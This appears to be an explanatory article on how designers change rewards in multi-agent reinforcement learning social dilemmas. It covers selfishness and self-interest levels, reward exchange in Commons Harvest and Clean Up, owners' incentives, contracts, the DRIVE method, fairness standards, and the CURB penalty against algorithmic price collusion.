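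The extrinsic reward has a better claim to that status when it represents something outside the training code, particularly the aims of agents that somebody else controls. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars will have to deal with human drivers and competitors' cars, and it doesn't know whether its own will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it. The company can add a term for other people's time to its own cars' reward, but not to anyone else's. Other drivers keep their original incentives, so it matters whether the company's cars can cope with someone who exploits their courtesy. If one company ran every vehicle and cared only about total travel time, its cars would be a team, and the dilemma would exist only if the company scored each car separately, which it would have no reason to do.

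Researchers who model human behaviour can defend the description differently. If people dislike unequal outcomes, a game scored only in money or apples leaves out part of what they care about, and the transformed game is the more accurate model. Agapiou and colleagues describe a related research programme that aims to identify the social abilities and biases behind human cooperation and build them into AI systems. Cooperation in the transformed game could then help explain why people cooperate.

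This defence works only if the preferences come from evidence about people. A researcher could estimate the weights from people's choices in one task, then check whether agents with those weights behave as people do in another. Hughes and colleagues and McKee and colleagues picked weights for the results they gave, so those weights cannot explain cooperation in the same way. Even if a preference were measured well, the designer would still have given it to the agents, and they would have learned how to act on it.

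### Reporting a change to the problem

Garrido-Merchán's recommendation is consistent with both the objection and the replies. He accepts that giving each agent the sum of both rewards may be the right engineering decision, but writes that the designer must report it as "a change to the problem rather than as an acceleration of its solution".

For the unconditional cooperators in the earlier example, a report that followed this advice would give the weight on the other agent's reward and say that cooperation is a best response at that weight. It would also give the extrinsic reward per round, which is 3 when the agents play each other and 0 for an agent that meets a selfish learner. "The agents learned to cooperate" would then be a reasonable summary of the skill they acquired, and readers would not mistake it for a claim about the original dilemma.

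Some rewards that refer to the group don't need such a report. When a team already shares one reward, a designer can instead give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a fixed default action. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so Garrido-Merchán shows that the pure equilibria stay the same. Take a prisoner's dilemma where the summed payoffs are 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. With defection as the default, defecting always earns 0, while cooperating earns 6 − 5 = 1 with a cooperator and 5 − 2 = 3 with a defector.

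With difference rewards, the advantage of cooperating is the same as under the plain sum, but each agent's reward reflects only its own contribution. This addresses a problem that Xu and colleagues suspected in their utilitarian group, that agents could not tell which of their actions had helped. When a designer adds up individual rewards and then uses difference rewards, the first step changes the problem, and the second, subtracting the default, only makes the new problem easier to learn.

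## Judging the designer's change to the rewards

The weight on a prosocial term measures how much the designer changed the problem, but the weight needed varies widely between games. Who owns the agents may also affect whether the term lasts, and the agents may gain by harming people outside the game.

### How large a change a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the conflict between individual and group incentives by how much the payoffs must change to remove it. They add a multiple of the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which an outcome with the highest possible total is also a pure Nash equilibrium.

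The selfishness level is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, leaves no player better off deviating from an outcome that maximizes the total. Each deviation that would benefit the player who makes it has an appeal factor, which is the player's gain divided by the fall in the total. The multiple has to be at least as large as the highest appeal factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5. The appeal factor is 2/1, so the selfishness level is 2. At that multiple, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and defecting earns 5 + 2 × 5 = 15.

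Other measures express the same change on different scales. Xu and colleagues consider agents that each learn from (1 − α) times their own payoff plus α times the total. The altruism level they use is the smallest α at which an outcome with the best total becomes an equilibrium. The self-interest level of Willis and colleagues is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still preferred.

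| Measure | Reward each agent learns from | Value in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level | Own payoff plus a multiple of the total | 2 |
| Altruism level | (1 − α) × own payoff + α × total | 2/3 |
| Self-interest level | A share of own payoff, plus the rest of the other's | 0.6 |

With a selfishness level of 2, an agent's reward is three times its own payoff plus twice the other's. Dividing by 5 gives 60% of its own payoff and 40% of the other's, so the self-interest level is 60%. Dividing by 3 instead gives the other's payoff a weight of 2/3, the weight at which mutual cooperation became an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level stays the same if the designer adds a constant to every payoff or multiplies every payoff by the same positive number. The logarithmic version of Xu and colleagues' altruism level lacks this property.

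The self-interest level can be more demanding than the other two, because agents must prefer to cooperate whatever the others do. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, with the other payoffs still 5 and 0. An agent that defects on a cooperator now gains 1 and lowers the total by 3, so the selfishness level is 1/3. This corresponds to agents keeping 80% of their own reward, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, since an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 20% of 5, which is 1, and one that defects gets 2. Agents prefer to cooperate with a defector only if they keep less than 60%, so the self-interest level is 0.6 again.

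The selfishness level also depends on the number of players. In a public goods game where the group doubles all contributions and shares the result equally, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a level of 0.5 for four players and 0.98 for 100, because each contributor in the larger group gets back a smaller share of what it gives. In their prisoner's dilemma for many players, the level falls as the group grows. If cooperating costs a player 1 and gives each of the others 2, the level is 1 for two players and about 0.05 for eleven.

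For some games, no multiple is large enough. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose they start at the output that maximises their joint profit. A firm that produces slightly more gains roughly in proportion to the increase, while the joint profit hardly falls because it is at its peak. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the increase gets smaller, so the selfishness level is infinite. The joint maximum becomes an equilibrium only if each firm learns from the joint profit alone.

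### Estimates for Commons Harvest and Clean Up

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the self-interest level by training agents, because a designer cannot read it off a table in a game with many states. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The researchers begin with selfish agents, lower s in steps, and look for the point where the group's total reward stops improving. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder to pass because the agents must leave a selfish equilibrium they have already learned.

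Each agent has its own neural network and learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training starts with a single agent and adds the others one at a time, with no exchange of rewards. The agents then exchange a growing share of their rewards until each one receives the group average. Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes, and the researchers repeat the procedure five times. Their estimate is the largest s at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they measured.

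In Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven picked them all. With seven agents, exchanging rewards raised the average total from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, so Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level between these values. For Clean Up, also with seven agents, they place it between 0.25 and 0.29. The total there was 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, a difference they counted as significant because its p-value of 0.06 was below their cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would have been the same as for Commons Harvest.

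Levels of s are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because an agent divides what it gives away among all the others. At s = 0.25, an agent in these games keeps 25% of its reward and gives 12.5% to each of six others, so it values another's reward half as much as its own. In Commons Harvest, at s = 0.29, the weight is about 0.4. The two-agent dilemma requires a higher weight, 2/3, even though its agents keep much more of their reward (s = 0.6).

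The estimates also depend on the learning process. When Willis and colleagues started from policies trained alone in the environment, groups that kept slightly more than the estimated share also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. Even the best groups in Commons Harvest collected less than a single agent did alone, so the best total in training was below what the game allows. A better learner might give a different estimate.

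In the same test, agents that kept their estimated share of their own reward did better than agents that shared their rewards fully. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily tell which of its actions led to reward. A designer may therefore have a practical reason to make the smallest change that works, even if they don't mind altering the original problem.

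Before changing the rewards, a designer should check that they are causing the poor result. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Five agents look for mushrooms. A red one gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 shared among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 shared among the others. Orange ones destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow. Agents that trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, which looks like the result of a social dilemma.

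Willis and colleagues tested this by mixing the selfish policies with more cooperative ones in every proportion. In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the total, but an agent always earned more by defecting. In Externality Mushrooms, agents generally earned more by cooperating, and the total was highest with one defector. Eating green mushrooms benefited a selfish agent because it led to more green mushrooms, which others later ate and shared. PPO did not learn this because the benefit came many steps after the choice. Agents learned it when the group started small, since a green mushroom then gives each of them a larger share immediately.

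The poor scores came from a failure to learn, so a prosocial term would have been the wrong remedy. Adding players gradually solved the problem without changing the rewards. Potential-based shaping might also have helped, by rewarding players before the delayed benefit arrived.

### When different owners choose the rewards

A company that owns every agent, like the one that ran every vehicle in the earlier example, can give them all the same prosocial term and keep it there. If the agents have separate owners, each owner chooses its own agent's rewards, and an owner who would earn more without the term can remove it.

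Suppose two owners each choose the reward for their own agent. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and each owner receives its agent's extrinsic reward. In the first case, each owner chooses between a selfish agent and an unconditionally prosocial one, which weights the other agent's reward heavily enough that it always cooperates. The first number in each cell is Owner 1's payoff.

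| | Owner 2 picks selfish | Owner 2 picks prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 picks selfish** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Owner 1 picks prosocial** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

The owners face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents faced. Each owner does better by picking a selfish agent, whatever the other owner does, so the prosocial term resolves the conflict between the agents only by moving it to their owners.

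Inequity aversion gives a different result. Let each owner choose between a selfish agent and an inequity-averse one with β of at least 0.4, and suppose that agents can recognise each other's type. As before, an inequity-averse agent defects against a selfish one, and two inequity-averse agents are in a Stag Hunt. If those two coordinate on cooperation, the owners' payoffs are:

| | Owner 2 picks selfish | Owner 2 picks inequity-averse |
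|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 picks selfish** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Owner 1 picks inequity-averse** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Inequity aversion is now weakly dominant. If both owners choose it, each earns 3, and an owner who removed it would earn only 1. If the other owner doesn't choose it, it makes no difference. The term helps its owner because it makes the agent's cooperation depend on who the other agent is, which gives the other owner a reason to choose a prosocial reward. An agent that cooperated unconditionally would not provide that reason.

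However, two inequity-averse agents can also defect against each other in equilibrium. Every cell of the table then becomes 1, 1, and the owners have no reason to choose the term. Even if two such agents would cooperate, when both owners start with selfish agents, neither gains by adding the term alone. If adding it lowers an owner's payoff by 0.1, an owner who adds it alone gets 0.9 instead of 1. The owners then face a Stag Hunt themselves, and each has a reason to add the term only if they expect the other to add it too.

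Whether agents can tell whom they are facing matters even more. Suppose they cannot, and some agents in a large population are inequity-averse and cooperate with everyone. Selfish agents then earn more on average, because defection still dominates in extrinsic reward, so owners will replace the cooperators. If the inequity-averse agents protect themselves by always defecting, they earn the same as selfish agents and the inequity-aversion term has no effect.

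Economists study such choices as strategic delegation, in which one party sets a representative's incentives partly to influence what others do. For example, a firm's owner might pay a manager for sales as well as profit, so that rivals expect high output and reduce their own. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player.

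The profitable distortion need not be prosocial. If Owner 2's agent gives weight 0.5 to the other agent's reward, its best response to a defector is to cooperate, so Owner 1 gets 5 if its own agent is selfish. If Owner 1 had also planned to use a weight of 0.5, it would do better to make its agent more selfish and let the other agent see this.

In a related literature, evolution takes the place of the owners. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models randomly matched individuals who act on their subjective preferences, while their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. The preferences correspond to subjective rewards and the actual payoffs to extrinsic ones. A stable outcome must be efficient if individuals can observe each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs if they cannot. Mutual defection is the only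 equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation cannot be a stable outcome there if preferences are hidden.

To solve the problem of recognition, other agents need to know how an artificial agent will act, and its published reward function is only indirect evidence of that. An owner could publish an inequity-averse reward and deploy an agent trained on something else. If others trusted the published reward and cooperated, the owner would get 5. For a prosocial term to survive among competing owners, they therefore need some way to check the deployed agent as well as its stated reward.

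### Changes the agents agree to

Agents can also agree to change their rewards themselves, without a designer imposing the change. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds formal contracts to multi-agent reinforcement learning. A contract can require agents to transfer reward to each other depending on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agents agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator will transfer 2.5 to the cooperator. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, more than the 1 for defecting too, so cooperation dominates. If the contract takes effect only when both agents sign, each expects 3 with it and 1 without it, so selfish agents have a reason to sign.

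Christoffersen and colleagues prove the much more general result that, in any Markov game that the agents observe fully, a rich enough set of possible contracts makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium socially optimal. In such an equilibrium, the agents' policies are best responses to each other from every point in the game onwards, so it cannot rely on threats that an agent would not want to carry out. The theorem does not guarantee that agents will learn such an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues also discuss practical difficulties with learning to use contracts and propose a training method that reached high total rewards in their experiments.

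Like a prosocial term, a contract changes the payoffs, but each agent still maximizes only its own reward. The change is part of the rules of the game, and something has to enforce it. Owners who do not trust each other's training code may still accept a contract if they trust the party that collects the payments.

A contract also moves reward from one agent to another, whereas a guilt penalty lowers an agent's subjective reward without giving anything to anyone else. The difference matters most when agents specialise. Willis and colleagues recorded a Clean Up group in which one agent had learned to clean full-time and harvested no apples. Suppose six others harvest 100 apples each, and every agent keeps 25% of its reward and splits the rest equally among the other agents. If the agents actually exchange rewards, each harvester ends up with 87.5 and the cleaner with 75. If the exchange exists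 only in the training code, the harvesters have 100 each and the cleaner has nothing.

Willis and colleagues treat reward exchange as a contract and suggest that fishing nations could exchange a fixed proportion of their profits. A single proportion is simpler to agree on than payments for every combination of actions, but it may suit some parties badly. Willis and colleagues propose extending their method to a general self-interest level, which would allow different proportions for different types of agent.

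*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a method in which agents adjust each other's rewards during training. After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts.

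Suppose Row repeatedly defects on a cooperating Column. Row sends its reward of 5, and Column, whose average reward is 0, sends back 0 − 5 = −5. Row's reward becomes 5 − 5 = 0 and Column's becomes 0 + 5 = 5. If both always cooperate or both always defect, the difference is 0 and their rewards stay the same. DRIVE swaps the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

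By the measures above, this is a very large change. After the swap, each agent receives the other's original reward in every cell of the table. It is as if each kept none of its own reward, although it could keep 60% in this dilemma.

DRIVE has the advantage of adapting when the scale of rewards changes. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, so do the differences between them, and fixed incentives may then be too small. Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in three kinds of game while rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated. DRIVE mostly kept its level of cooperation, with brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. A method with fixed payments usually got worse.

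Inequity aversion also did poorly in these tests, but the tests used the weights α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma they included, which has payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when β is at least 1/3. These weights were therefore a poor choice for that game, and the poor result doesn't show that inequity aversion cannot support cooperation in it.

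DRIVE depends on agents following its protocol honestly. Altmann and colleagues write that a defector who sends no requests may temporarily avoid the penalty, and that false responses could impose unjustified penalties on others. They argue that withholding messages brings no lasting advantage, but if every agent does so, the agents are back in the original game, where mutual defection can be an equilibrium. If the agents had different owners, someone would have to verify their messages.

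### Which agents benefit

Even when every agent accepts a change, the designer still has to decide what counts as a good result. Apt and Schäfer use the sum of the players' rewards, as do both papers by Willis and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, this sum is highest under mutual cooperation, but mutual defection ranks just as high under a standard based only on the gap between payoffs.

Xu and colleagues prefer proportional fairness, which comes from research on dividing network capacity among users. A result is proportionally fair if the agents' percentage gains and losses from switching to any alternative add up to zero or less. Such a result also maximises the product of the agents' payoffs.

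| Payoffs | Total | Gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 and 4 | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

The first result has the highest total, the third is the most equal, and the second is proportionally fair. Moving from the second result (6 and 4) to the first (10 and 1) would give the first agent 67% more and the second agent 75% less, which adds up to −8%.

Xu and colleagues argue against maximising the total with the example of a healthy person who donates a kidney to save a stranger. The stranger gains more than the donor loses, so a designer who maximised the total would require the donation. But proportional fairness also has a problem, because percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set. If both agents received an extra 20 in every case, the first result would have a product of 30 × 21 = 630 and the second 26 × 24 = 624, so the standard would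 now favour the more unequal result. A designer who uses proportional fairness therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as what each agent would have without any agreement.

The Cleanup experiments by Xu and colleagues do not settle the choice. Their utilitarian group had the lower total, so it failed by the utilitarian standard, and the comparison does not show how equal a successful utilitarian group would have been.

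Equality can also come from making the better-off worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. If an inequity-averse agent with α = 1 receives a reward of 2 while another agent receives 4, its subjective reward is 2 − 2 = 0. If both received only 1, its subjective reward would be 1, so it prefers the result in which both have less. The envious agents in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest groups lost much of the gain from extra apples to fines. A designer who reports only a measure of equality could present a loss for everyone as an improvement.

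Equal payoffs may also be the wrong aim if some agents contribute more. Altmann and colleagues criticise existing methods that suppress useful differences in performance between agents. In Clean Up, if cleaning is a burden, dividing the apples equally would be unfair to the agents that cleaned, but the reward function doesn't penalise cleaning. Fairness then depends on a burden that none of the three standards can measure from the rewards.

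### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

All of these standards count only the players' payoffs. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two sellers who cooperate by charging a high price. They earn 3 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one. If their customers gain 4 in total at high prices and 10 at low prices, the total including customers is 10 when the sellers cooperate and 12 when they compete. A prosocial term that made the sellers' agents cooperate would help the sellers and hurt their customers. Similarly, Cournot competition has an infinite selfishness level, which means it is hard to get the firms to maximize their joint profit, and this is good for their customers.

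In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) change rewards to break up this kind of cooperation. They begin with a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice filed against RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company's pricing software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases. Earlier research had found that Q-learning agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating. An agent that undercuts the other triggers a price war, and the threat of one keeps prices up. Permanent retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way.

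Their method, CURB, penalises an agent for acting differently after a rival defects than after the rival cooperates. It measures this as half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's action probabilities in the two cases. The result is 0 if the agent ignores what its rival did, and 1 if it always cooperates after cooperation and always defects after defection. The agent's reward is its profit minus λ times this number. Unlike the other terms discussed so far, the penalty depends on the agent's whole policy, so it applies even in rounds when the agent has no occasion to retaliate.

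In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that retaliate permanently would each earn 3 − λ per round. If one of them switched to cooperating unconditionally, it would earn the full 3, because its partner would still cooperate. It therefore gains by giving up its threat, and its partner then gains by defecting. Sivachandran and Paleja prove for two players that, if λ is large enough, the modified Q-learning cannot settle at any equilibrium of this retaliatory kind. Policies that always play the one-shot equilibrium incur no penalty and remain stable.

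The theorem does not guarantee competitive prices, because both agents might go on charging high prices without any threat. CURB therefore also trains the agents on made-up experiences in which one undercuts its rival and suffers no retaliation. CURB was tested in simulated price competition between two sellers, using a collusion index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. The average index was 0.88 without the method and about 0.003 with it at λ = 0.2. The reward penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the made-up experiences alone had little effect, so the result depended on both.

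CURB also reduced collusion among three sellers, in Cournot competition and with neural networks, although the theorem does not cover three players. Sivachandran and Paleja infer customers' gains from lower profits rather than measuring them separately. This is reasonable in these simulated markets but would need checking elsewhere, because a firm's profits can also fall when its costs rise.

The same penalty could do harm if applied to a shared resource. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, for example, it would discourage the envious agent from fining agents that over-pick. Sivachandran and Paleja leave the designer to define which actions count as defection, so that the penalty can target only coordination that hurts outsiders. To do this, the designer has to know who the outsiders are and how the agents' actions affect them, which the agents' rewards don't show.

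CURB needs no central control over the market, because it modifies each agent's own learning. But two sellers who earn 3 each by colluding and 1 each by competing gain by leaving it out, so a regulator or someone else with authority over both would have to require it. In the earlier cases, by contrast, separate owners could gain from a term that made their agents cooperate with one another.
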